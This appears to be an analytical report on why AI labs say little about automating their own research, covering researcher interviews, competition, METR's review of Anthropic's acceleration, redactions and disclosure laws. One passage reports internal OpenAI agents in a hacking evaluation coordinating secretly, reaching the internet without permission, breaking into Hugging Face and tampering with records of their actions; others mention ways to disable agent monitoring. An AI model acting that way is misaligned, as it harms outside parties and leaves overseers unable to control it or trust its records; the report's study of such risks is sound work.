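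The trend toward less disclosure seems to have continued. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) cites Stanford's annual AI Index, which found that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index had dropped from 58 to 40. The transparency index scores developers on how much they disclose about their models. This is only indirect evidence about research agents, and the average can also fall when an index adds new companies or harder questions. In June 2026 The Information reported that frontier companies had cut back the research they publish. In October, TIME's *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026) described a new report as a rare look at how the labs pursue self-improving AI. But the decline isn't uniform, since Anthropic released code for two studies of research agents in the same year.

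### What 25 researchers expected

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked researchers what companies would do with models that can meaningfully speed up AI research. They invited 182 people, and 25 agreed to an interview of 40 to 60 minutes in August or September 2025. Seven worked at a frontier lab, four had done so before, nine were academics, and five worked at other companies or nonprofits. The team found seven participants through their papers, eight through conference workshops and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. All participants were anonymous. Field sorted their arguments into themes, and Claude classified each transcript on the main questions.

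According to the paper's abstract, 17 of the 25 expected AI systems with advanced coding or research abilities to be increasingly reserved for companies or governments. In the results section, ten of the 20 who gave clear answers expected labs to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six gave a more complicated answer, for example that it would depend on the company. No combination of these groups adds up to 17, so the abstract may rest on a looser reading of the transcripts, and ten out of 20 is the safer figure.

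The interviewees gave arguments on both sides, and some gave several.

| Argument | Number of interviews |
|---|---|
| **For keeping the models internal** | |
| Release would help competitors | 12 |
| Computing power is scarce and worth more in the lab's own research | 10 |
| Release could spread dangerous abilities or let others copy the model | 6 |
| **For releasing them** | |
| Labs need revenue and investors | 10 |
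| Governments would step in to prevent secrecy | 7 |
| Some companies' business models or cultures favour openness | 6 |
| Outside customers can find valuable uses that a lab would miss | 4 |
| Secrets leak anyway | 3 |

These answers concern the release of models, but a lab could keep a model to itself and still publish how it used the model. One interviewee estimated that $100,000 of computing might replace $1 million in researchers' salaries, which is a good reason to use computing power for research instead of for customers. That argument hardly applies to papers, because publishing one uses almost no computing power. The arguments about competitors and security apply to both models and papers.

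The sample isn't random, and only about one in seven of those invited took part. People who had already thought about automated AI research were more likely to be invited and perhaps more likely to accept. The interviews are useful evidence of which arguments researchers find plausible, but weaker evidence of how companies decide, since only seven of the 25 interviewees worked at a frontier lab at the time.

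### Competition

A research method is worth more to a lab if its rivals don't have it. Suppose a method makes a lab's research s times as fast, and rivals need L months to discover or copy it. Over that time, the lab gains a lead of roughly

(s − 1) × L months.

A method that makes research 20 percent faster gives a lab a lead of about five months if the lab keeps it secret for two years. If the lab publishes the method immediately, the lead is close to zero. Failed experiments are worth hiding for the same reason, because a rival that reads about a dead end doesn't have to explore it.

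*What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) predicts an "incentive flip", a point at which a model speeds up research so much that a lab gains more by keeping it than by selling it. Pistillo and colleagues cite a company's similar prediction that whoever is ahead when models begin developing the next generation could turn that head start into a "durable lead".

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) write in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that automating AI research would give a company a major competitive edge. The paper's co-authors include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic.

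A short lead is worth more if AI progress speeds up further progress. Chan, Winter and colleagues represent this effect with r, the returns to research effort. Once AI research is fully automated, progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if it is below. They cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three subfields of AI, based on limited data. They calculate that if r stayed in that range and nothing else held research back, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half. A three-month lead would then be worth two and a half years of progress at today's pace. A lab that believes this has good reason to protect even a small lead.

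The competition is also international. The South China Morning Post's *China races against US for AI's holy grail* describes Chinese developers trying to close the gap with American labs on self-improving AI. A published method would help them as much as a rival American lab.

But keeping a method secret helps a lab only until others learn it. Chan, Winter and colleagues cite an estimate from May 2026 that open models lag the best closed ones by four months. If research methods spread about as quickly, hiding a 20 percent speed-up would gain a lab less than a month of extra progress.

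Methods also spread when people change jobs. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reports that Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines Lab, which she had co-founded, to lead work on recursive self-improvement at OpenAI. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic, had also worked at OpenAI. Researchers who move can't legally take code with them, but they know which approaches worked.

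The labs also sell some of the tools to their rivals. A startup founder interviewed by Field and colleagues thought people overestimate how likely secrecy is, because a lab that needs to raise another $20 billion every year can't hold back its best product. But selling a model doesn't reveal how the lab organises its agents, so labs can respond to commercial pressure by selling strong models and still keep their research methods private.

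### Private code and unreleased models

A second possible reason is that outsiders couldn't reproduce the work even if a lab described it. An internal agent may depend on a large private codebase, records of past experiments and a model that nobody else can use. Because reproducibility is a normal scientific standard, the lab might decide that a paper about the agent isn't worth writing.

Much of the labs' most advanced work depends on unreleased models. In its November review of Anthropic, METR traced the company's recent speed-up to models it had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives their codenames as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and says Anthropic finished training them between July and October 2026. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* adds that three internal models were better than any the public had seen.

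Outsiders might not be able to reproduce research that relies on an unreleased model, but a lab can still publish how it divided work among agents, how often they failed and when people stepped in, without giving anyone access to the model. Anthropic did much of this when it reported how Sonnet 5 had worked on an early version of Opus 4.8, which outsiders couldn't use. The obstacle is also often temporary, because a lab could publish after the model goes on sale.

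Dependence on private systems doesn't explain every omission. When OpenAI showed the prompt that instructed GPT-5.6 Sol to train a smaller model, it blacked out part of it. Readers could have understood the missing words without access to OpenAI's systems, so the company presumably had another reason for hiding them.

Observers usually give this reason, rather than developers. It probably applies to much internal work, but it is a better reason to publish only part of the work than to publish nothing.

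### Safety and security

Developers may keep the work internal for safety reasons, either because a published method might help someone build a dangerous model or because a strong model might be unsafe to release at all.

Developers have stated the concern about methods. Besides the policies from 2018 and 2023, Anthropic has set a threshold at which AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. 80,000 Hours explains that Anthropic plans to make its AI harder to steal and to set up monitoring throughout its AI development by the time it reaches that threshold. Pistillo and colleagues note that the company has said this may happen soon. If a lab considers a model worth protecting from theft because it can speed up research so much, it may also want to protect the instructions for using it.

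A description of internal agents could also help attackers. In the RAND research paper *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) warn that these agents have insider-level access to a lab's most sensitive code, data and models. Someone who took control of one could subtly influence future models. A detailed account of which systems the agents can reach, and how the lab monitors them, would make such an attack easier.

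There is strong evidence that some internal models are unfit for release. In July 2026, OpenAI gave about 1,200 internal agents hacking evaluations to complete in isolation. Chan, Winter and colleagues recount that the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They also tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. Governments may also intervene. Field writes that the US government temporarily suspended access to Anthropic's Mythos model.

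However, a lab could withhold a dangerous model and still describe how its researchers used it. OpenAI also weakens the argument for withholding methods by selling GPT-6.2 Astra, which it rates "High" for AI self-improvement. Access to that model would probably help most people who want to automate AI research more than a paper about how OpenAI's staff use it. A recipe for training a frontier model is only useful to someone with thousands of GPUs. Apart from governments, nearly everyone with that many GPUs is a competitor, so the readers who pose a safety risk are largely the same ones who pose a commercial threat.

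Safety can also be an argument for openness. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reports that in December 2025 OpenAI described recursive self-improvement as potentially dangerous if researchers don't share information about it. This is compatible with OpenAI's earlier position, because a lab can share findings about risks and keep its training methods private. But a lab therefore can't justify general silence about automated research simply by citing safety.

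Labs have published some information that an attacker might want. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic acknowledging that there are "simple ways to disable monitoring" of its agents. A lab that put security above everything else would be unlikely to admit this, even without giving the details.

Who a lab shares its methods with can help show whether it keeps them unpublished to prevent misuse or to stay ahead of competitors. A lab worried only about misuse could share them confidentially with governments, or even with other labs that have good security. If it withheld them even from recipients it considered trustworthy, competition would be the more likely reason.

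### Staff time and measurement

Publishing takes time that researchers could spend on the next model. To release an internal research agent, staff would have to separate it from the company's other systems, remove secrets from the code and logs, document what remains and answer questions afterwards. A lab that believes it is racing competitors might be unwilling to spend even a month on this.

This explanation is plausible, but it is mostly an inference. The cost of writing is also falling. Agents can already draft a paper for around $10, though often a poor one, and they could also help clean up code and prepare documentation. People would still have to check that the paper was accurate and revealed nothing important, and the labs' most experienced researchers would be best placed to do that.

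The difficulty of measurement is better documented. Companies don't agree on what to measure. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), some count any contribution by AI to a model's improvement as recursive self-improvement, while others reserve the term for systems that improve themselves fully autonomously. Recursive self-improvement began years ago under the broad definition, when researchers started using models to write code for the next generation, but it hasn't happened yet under the narrow one.

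Estimates of the speedup also differ, but they measure different things. METR's best estimate was that Anthropic had become about twice as fast at improving its models, though 80,000 Hours gives the plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times. According to The Indian Express, staff who used the company's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR compared the pace of progress with that of a year before, when Anthropic's staff already used AI, while the staff compared themselves with having no AI. The staff were also judging their own work, in informal polls and interviews, and a person can get far more done without a matching increase in how fast the company's models improve.

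Simple counts of agent activity are even harder to interpret. Pistillo and colleagues mention a mathematics project in which OpenAI ran around 10,000 agents for 88 hours and generated 130 billion tokens. They estimate that one person would need at least 3,500 years to read it all full-time. The ratio of AI output to human output would be enormous, but readers could learn almost nothing from it about who made the important decisions.

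Uncertainty about measurement is a weak explanation for why labs withhold the data behind the impressive totals they release. A careful company might hesitate to publish a figure that readers could misunderstand, but labs often publish such figures with warnings attached, as OpenAI did with its agent-workdays and Anthropic with its merged code.

Better measurement would also require information that labs have commercial reasons to protect. Chan, Winter and colleagues explain that estimating r requires knowing how companies divide their spending among staff, computing power for experiments and computing power for agents. A rival could learn a lot about a lab's strategy from that breakdown.

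### Investors and regulators

A public claim about self-improving AI can affect a company's share price, its treatment by regulators and any later lawsuit. In the United States, a company that sells shares to the public can be liable for misleading statements in its offering documents. Lawyers might therefore object to a loosely defined claim that AI "leads" a quarter of the company's research, or insist on so many qualifications that staff prefer to say nothing.

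Some evidence suggests that labs connect self-improvement with their financial plans. R&D World, citing a report in The Information, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the faster self-improvement looks likely to be, "the more it could be advantageous to delay an IPO" (initial public offering, a company's first sale of shares on a stock market). He said that technology and the world might change in surprising ways, and that a company might do better to be private while that happened. Private companies have to disclose less than public ones, but Altman didn't say that OpenAI wanted to avoid disclosure.

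Anthropic's behaviour doesn't fit the liability argument very well. In *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?*, the Hindustan Times expected the company to go public before the end of 2026. In the months before that date, Anthropic published its figures on code and its automation index, and let METR into the company for 11 weeks. The figures may have been intended partly for investors. Field's essay notes that companies have every incentive to exaggerate their capabilities, and legal caution would have to outweigh that incentive.

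A company may say less if it fears that its words will be used to justify new regulation, but reporting laws can require it to say more. Liability is the least documented reason. It is an inference from how companies generally behave, and in the statements described here, no developer gives it as a reason for not publishing.

### Pressures to publish

Labs also have an incentive to publish, because researchers build careers on published work and may be harder to hire if they can never publish. The Information reports that Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of Databricks and Perplexity, is trying to persuade academics to publish openly instead of joining the big technology companies. He treats the freedom to publish as something that could compete with the labs' salaries, but the labs' continued success in hiring suggests that many researchers will give up that freedom for the pay.

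Reputation is a more visible incentive. Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* reports that companies talk openly about how close they are to recursive self-improvement. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, it said the model had helped build itself. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, publicly described stages of AI adoption in organisations and placed Anthropic at the third, moving towards the fourth. Such claims attract customers, investors and recruits without giving competitors much to copy.

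Labs also want to influence policy, which is hard to do without evidence. Anthropic's June post on AI building itself supported the company's call for the world to have the option to slow down or pause frontier development. The *Hindustan Times* article raises the cynical reading that any market leader would like its competitors to stop, but describes Anthropic's leaders as sincere. Field describes a later statement in which more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies warned that their companies might be close to automating AI research. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. The companies will find it harder to argue that the public doesn't need to know about their progress now that they have asked governments to act on this warning.

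Public evidence can do much to support arguments about automating AI research. In Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), Jack Clark, who has access to Anthropic's internal information, drew on METR's published chart of the length of tasks AI systems can complete. He evidently thought he could make a serious case to outsiders with material they could look up themselves.

Safety commitments add a more formal pressure. If a company promises to take precautions once AI speeds up its research by a certain amount, it has to assess whether it has reached that point, and outsiders will expect to see the result. Anthropic addressed this question in its August 2026 risk report. Chan, Winter and colleagues ask policymakers to consider requiring standardised reports on automated research, and senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic put their names to the proposal.

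Most of these pressures give labs more reason to announce progress than to publish methods. Customers, investors and politicians can respond to a single percentage, and few would read the code. Only the wish to recruit researchers, and perhaps to have other scientists check safety work, gives labs much reason to publish reproducible work. Together with competition, this would explain why labs say a lot about how far automation has gone but little about how their internal agents work.

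### Startups can be closed too

Like the frontier labs, several new companies aim to automate AI research. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and several other leading researchers left to found Discovery Loop, which aims to speed up machine-learning research and eventually automate it. Google is providing money and computing power, and the investment firms Khosla Ventures and Radical Ventures led the funding, according to Axios. The company plans to use its research system first to improve its own AI architectures. If that works, it will have good reason to keep each improvement from competitors.

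Recursive Superintelligence, led by the AI researcher Richard Socher, has raised hundreds of millions of dollars for self-improving AI. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* also lists Ricursive Intelligence and Mirendil among the companies in the field. In the Der Spiegel article *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*, Schlak (2026) describes companies raising similar sums because they think a breakthrough is near.

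A startup of this kind may have a stronger commercial reason for secrecy than OpenAI or Google. A frontier lab has customers, a famous product and large amounts of computing power, and would keep them all if a research method leaked. If a startup's main asset is its method, it could lose most of its value by publishing it. A startup also has fewer outside users and receives less attention from regulators and evaluators, so it may be under less pressure to explain itself.

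But a young company also has to show investors and recruits that its approach works. Sakana AI did this by publishing The AI Scientist with its code, which made the small company well known. Analemma kept its FARS pipeline closed. Both companies automate research papers, so neither company size nor subject explains the difference. It is too early to know whether Discovery Loop and Recursive Superintelligence will publish their systems or keep them closed.

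## Whether outsiders can check what the labs report

Readers of OpenAI's task success rates or Anthropic's automation index have to trust the company that calculated them. Outsiders can sometimes find a problem by comparing published figures, but most checks require records that only the company has. METR got access to many such records at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, and its review is probably the most thorough outside check of automated AI research so far.

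### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working inside Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out a week later. The team wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration was due to AI, and whether anything was likely to hold back further progress.

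Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's summary of the data it saw from Anthropic. Anthropic supplied benchmark scores for unreleased models, along with sample tasks and answers. It also supplied staff surveys and records of computing power, headcount, spending on agents and efficiency gains in training. METR interviewed about 15 people and worked closely with two researchers who specialise in measuring the company's acceleration. Anthropic refused a few requests for data and kept some sensitive topics out of the interviews.

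*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR did not try the unreleased models itself and had not asked to. METR could examine how Anthropic had calculated a result but could not rerun the benchmarks, so it relied on Anthropic having tested the models properly.

Anthropic could also remove any non-public information from the published version. METR had the right to disclose that material had been removed and whether it mattered to METR's findings. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. A public table lists what is missing, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks.

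### How the capability index works

METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index can compare models even if no two have taken exactly the same tests. It assumes that each model has a capability C and each benchmark has a difficulty D, and that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where a describes how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A computer searches for the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores. A model's C, after rescaling, is its place on the index.

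Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and an a of 0.2. A model with a capability of 150 should get half the answers right, one at 160 should get 88 percent, one at 170 should get 98 percent, and one at 175 about 99.3 percent. The last five points of capability change the score by little more than one percentage point, which a few badly written questions could hide. This is a practical problem for AECI because, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes, Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

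The index also mainly covers tasks with checkable answers, so a model might gain many more points by improving only at well-specified coding tasks than by becoming much better at choosing research questions.

### A jump or a lasting change

METR found that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had made about as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two.

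A few models can give a misleading impression of a trend. In spring 2026, Anthropic fitted a straight line to the scores of its best models up to Claude Opus 4.6. The line rose about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above it, or about five months of extra progress. Opus 4.7, released later, was only one point above it. From these two models, a reader could reasonably conclude that Mythos was a one-time jump and that the underlying pace had not changed.

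Forecasts depend heavily on whether a gain is a one-time jump or a lasting increase in pace. If the trend is 14 points a year, a one-time jump of six points raises the first year's gain to 20, or 1.4 times the trend, and the second year's gain returns to 14. If the pace has risen to 1.9 times the trend, the gain is about 27 points in both years. With only a handful of models and noisy scores, the first year's data may not be enough to tell the two cases apart.

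Access to unreleased models helped METR check what the lab reported. Brinsa reports that these models made a lasting change look more plausible than a single leap. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7, and METR attributed its own higher figure to the newer models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). With only the released models, outsiders would have had a much weaker case for a lasting change.

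The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only errors in the models' scores. METR also tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. This is a serious weakness, since 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration. METR's overall judgement that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast also draws on evidence that Anthropic removed, and some of the team disagreed. METR said a true figure near 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it.

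When METR included models from all developers in the comparison, the acceleration was 1.4, compared with 1.9 for Anthropic's models alone. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Either way, 1.9 is a poor estimate for the industry.

An outside check can also be less independent than it looks. Benjamin Todd wrote that outsiders thought Mythos was on trend on Epoch AI's index, while Anthropic's version suggested about six months of progress in little more than two. One of his readers objected that both estimates used Anthropic's data. If so, the disagreement was about how to analyse one company's figures, which nobody had tested.

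### How much of it was due to AI

Faster progress doesn't prove that AI is doing more of the research. To test for acceleration on four measures, Epoch AI fitted various curves to past results and checked which curve best predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four had accelerated, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. People could have invented those models without help from AI.

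METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current speed-up, but stresses that this is uncertain. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and now try far more with AI. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share.

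The 80 percent figure is therefore a judgement by people who saw a lot of evidence, and readers cannot reconstruct it from the public version. If AI's share were only half, the implications for recursive self-improvement would be quite different, because hiring and other human causes don't automatically grow with each new model.

### Twelve times as productive

The company's staff reported a twelvefold gain in productivity for October in informal Slack polls, voting with emoji reactions. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence.

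In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked people how much AI had increased the value of their work, and its own staff gave lower answers than any other subgroup. METR suspects that its staff remembered earlier findings about the gap between perceived and real gains. In its early 2025 experiment, experienced open-source developers believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster, when it had slowed them down by 19 percent. The tools have improved greatly since then, but people may still be poor judges of their own speed.

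The question of how much more productive AI makes staff is also ambiguous. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines the fourfold gain that staff had reported. Read strictly, a fourfold gain means the company would be equally happy if all its technical staff lost AI but did four hours of work in every hour, in meetings as well as at the keyboard. The essay calls a gain that large very unlikely. A person who answers "four times" may only mean that some tasks now take a quarter as long.

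A twelvefold speedup on some work is compatible with a twofold speedup overall. By Amdahl's law, if staff do 55 percent of their work 12 times as fast and the other 45 percent at the old speed, they finish all of it about twice as fast. We can't tell from the polls whether the actual split was close to this.

### Whether METR contradicts Anthropic

METR's result looks hard to reconcile with Anthropic's September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published shortly before, which found no sustained doubling attributable to AI. Zvi reports the card's estimate as a speed-up of at least 1.5.

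The two findings can both be right, because METR's 1.9 covers all causes. To isolate AI's part, one has to decide what a share of a speed-up means. One can take 80 percent of the added speed, so that a total acceleration of s gives

AI's factor = 1 + 0.8 × (s − 1).

Or one can treat AI and the other causes as factors that multiply each other, which gives

AI's factor = s^0.8.

| Total acceleration | AI's factor, by added speed | AI's factor, by multiplication |
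|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (low end of the interval) | 1.40 | 1.38 |
| 1.9 (main estimate) | 1.72 | 1.67 |
| 2.8 (high end of the interval) | 2.44 | 2.28 |

At the main estimate, AI's factor is about 1.7 by either method, which is less than a doubling. Even if AI had caused all of the acceleration, the factor would be 1.9. But AI alone would have doubled the pace if the total acceleration were above about 2.25 by the first method or 2.4 by the second, and both values lie within METR's interval. The results are compatible, but METR's data don't rule out that Anthropic was wrong.

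The comparison also depends on the baseline. METR compared the recent pace with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025, when Anthropic's researchers already had some help from AI. In its August risk report, Anthropic compared its pace with the pace it would have had without AI. If AI had already made research 20 percent faster in the earlier period, a further factor of 1.7 would bring its total effect to 1.2 × 1.7, or just over 2. Whether the company has reached a doubling can therefore depend on a small difference in the earlier speedup, which was poorly measured.

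This matters because a doubling is also Anthropic's threshold for extra precautions. Zvi quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as saying that the company seems to have crossed it already.

### What the public version left out

METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and found a difference that no outsider could have noticed. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) then reported that the research was not yet moving twice as fast.

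The private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said a total above 2 was plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public sentence was consistent with these numbers, but it gave readers little idea how close the numbers were to the threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's verdict that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring."

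In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the longer assessment, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of mid-July was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, and it disputed how the company had presented the evidence.

An outside review may also lead a company to revise what it publishes. After criticising the February risk report, METR expected Anthropic to change the public text. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) took those changes into account and included an appendix on the differences between its two reviews. METR still objected that Anthropic's argument had overlooked that AI could greatly speed up research well before it automated all of it.

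### The price of access

In a statement reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that an exact account of what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR worries about. He added that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that Anthropic would soon publish its own analysis.

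His argument is stronger for a description of a new training method, which could certainly help a rival, than for a bare estimate of how much faster the company's algorithms are improving. A rival would probably have less use for the estimate, though it might learn from it how much progress is possible. Readers can't judge whether Anthropic withheld the right passages, because they don't know what those passages contain.

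METR has worked under similar terms, and its public evidence suffered much less. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI of the risk that agents inside these companies operate without permission. Except where METR says otherwise, the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions. The subject probably explains much of the difference, because disclosing a weakness in how a company monitors its agents is embarrassing but wouldn't help a rival train a better model.

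METR's independence also has limits. It took no payment from Anthropic, but it received free model use for the project. One team member had discussed a job with the company and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Halfway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion on it. METR also acknowledged that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

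These are reasons to want more than one reviewer, but they don't suggest that METR exaggerated. Its staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, because each advance usually takes more effort than the last. Anthropic, the company it was reviewing, also broadly agreed with the result, though it was preparing to sell shares and had little reason to object to a finding of rapid progress.

### Checks that need no access

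Outsiders can also learn something from a single published figure. In July, METR (2026) took Anthropic's statement that its engineers now merge eight times as much code and asked what this implied for research as a whole. In one standard economic model, if researchers used to spend a share β of their time coding and their code output grows by a factor of M, their total output grows by a factor of

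M^β.

If coding took up half of researchers' time, the gain is 8^0.5, or about 2.8. METR found a gain of more than two in every model it tried. These calculations assume that a line of code is worth as much as before, and Anthropic itself thinks the eightfold figure overstates the gain. If only half the code were useful, M would be 4 and the formula would give 2. If coding had taken up only a quarter of researchers' time, an M of 8 would give about 1.7.

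Such calculations are useful because anyone can change the assumptions and see the effect. But they measure researchers' output, which can grow much faster than the models improve.

Ramez Naam also worked from published data when he calculated that agents reliably finish only very short tasks inside the labs. His criticism of benchmarks also applies to METR's result, because AECI consists largely of benchmarks. If scores on well-specified tasks are a poor guide to messy research, a doubling of their growth rate is weaker evidence about research than it seems.

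However, Naam and METR do not directly contradict each other. Naam asks how long a task an agent can finish with high reliability, and METR asks how quickly a company's models are improving. An agent that fails on long tasks can still speed up a researcher who gives it many short ones. METR was told that AI speeds up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people, with few fully autonomous contributions so far, which largely fits Naam's picture. They disagree mainly about the implications. Naam sees tools that still need close supervision, while METR sees a significant risk that progress could accelerate further, because it found no major bottleneck for the next 12 months. METR was not confident in that finding, and Anthropic removed much of the evidence for it.

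Both analyses show how much outsiders depend on which data the labs choose to publish. Naam could make his calculation because OpenAI and Google had published success rates on internal tasks. If a company doesn't like the results of such an analysis, it can stop publishing the figures, unless the law requires it to publish them.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers some internal use of AI. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a framework that covers how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those risks. The summaries are exempt from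 California's public records law, so the public won't normally see them.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain kinds of conduct, such as help with weapons of mass destruction, an unsupervised cyberattack or escape from the developer's control. A company whose agents lead a quarter of its research has no duty to publish that figure. The figure would come up only if the company had assessed automated research as a route to such a catastrophe.

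Companies may also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or security. But they must describe the kind of information they removed, justify its removal as far as they can, and keep the full version for five years. A contract between Anthropic and METR similarly gave METR the right to describe the redactions.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. After amendments, it largely follows the Californian law, but companies have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Neither law requires companies to report how quickly their research is accelerating.

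Companies can sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, though Meta has declined to. The code lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities that signatories should consider when they look for systemic risks. Signatories report their assessment to the EU's AI Office, and publish a summary only if that is needed to reduce such risks.

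The report covers what a model can do more than what the company does with it. A signatory must normally submit it by the time it puts the model on the European market, and by then its own researchers may have used the model for months. The AI Act's preamble also suggests that the duties don't apply to a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service and do not affect people's rights. Lawyers could argue about whether research on the next commercial model is essential to a product. These rules probably wouldn't require a lab to tell the public if it doubled the speed of its research with an unreleased model.

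### Evaluators who stay

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down and committed his company to embedded evaluators, outside reviewers who work inside a company. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment. McCandlish says METR's review began well before this pledge and is separate from it, but that it shows well why such evaluators are useful.

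Unlike METR, which had only 11 weeks, an evaluator who stays could record a forecast before a model is trained, compare it with the result, and notice if a company changed how it counts delegated tasks. METR's understanding of possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed data, so a longer stay might have given it a firmer answer.

But a permanent reviewer needs independence as well as access to the company's offices and systems. If the company can choose its evaluators, limit what they see and cut what they publish, readers will have the same problem they had with METR's report. Evaluators may also come to depend on the company, as auditors sometimes do on their clients. And if the company's pledge is voluntary, it can withdraw it just when its results become alarming.

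### Should reporting be compulsory?

OpenAI favours compulsory reporting, and its chief scientist put his name to the proposal by Chan, Winter and colleagues for standardised reports on automated research. The company has a commercial interest in a rule that also binds its rivals. If only one lab discloses its figures, it gives competitors information and gets none in return. If every lab must report at the same time, each loses some secrecy but learns about the others, and governments can compare the labs.

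Another argument for mandatory reporting is that labs could no longer choose when to publish. A lab that reports voluntarily can wait until the news is good, or until publishing helps it sell shares. Mandatory quarterly reports would show slowdowns as well as accelerations. Some commentators want to go further in Anthropic's case. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that the US Congress subpoena the company, and Zvi supports the idea. A subpoena could give legislators the full version of METR's report without making it public.

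Any such rule needs measures that mean the same thing at every company. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose several, including how companies divide research spending between staff and capital such as computing power, how researchers spend their time, and how often AI systems subvert human oversight. A count of hours or dollars is easier to audit than a company's claim that its agents "lead" a quarter of the work, but harder to interpret. For example, a company might spend more on computing only because it has more customers.

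One objection is that companies would manipulate whatever they had to report. Suppose a lab has 50 research tasks, and agents lead ten of them, or 20 percent. If the lab counted each check on a training run as a separate task, those ten could become 60 out of 100, and the share would rise to 60 percent without any change in the work. A lab that wanted to look less automated could add a brief human approval to each task. Auditors could catch crude changes like these, but they would find it much harder to tell whether a company had trained its models to do well on the benchmarks in a standard index.

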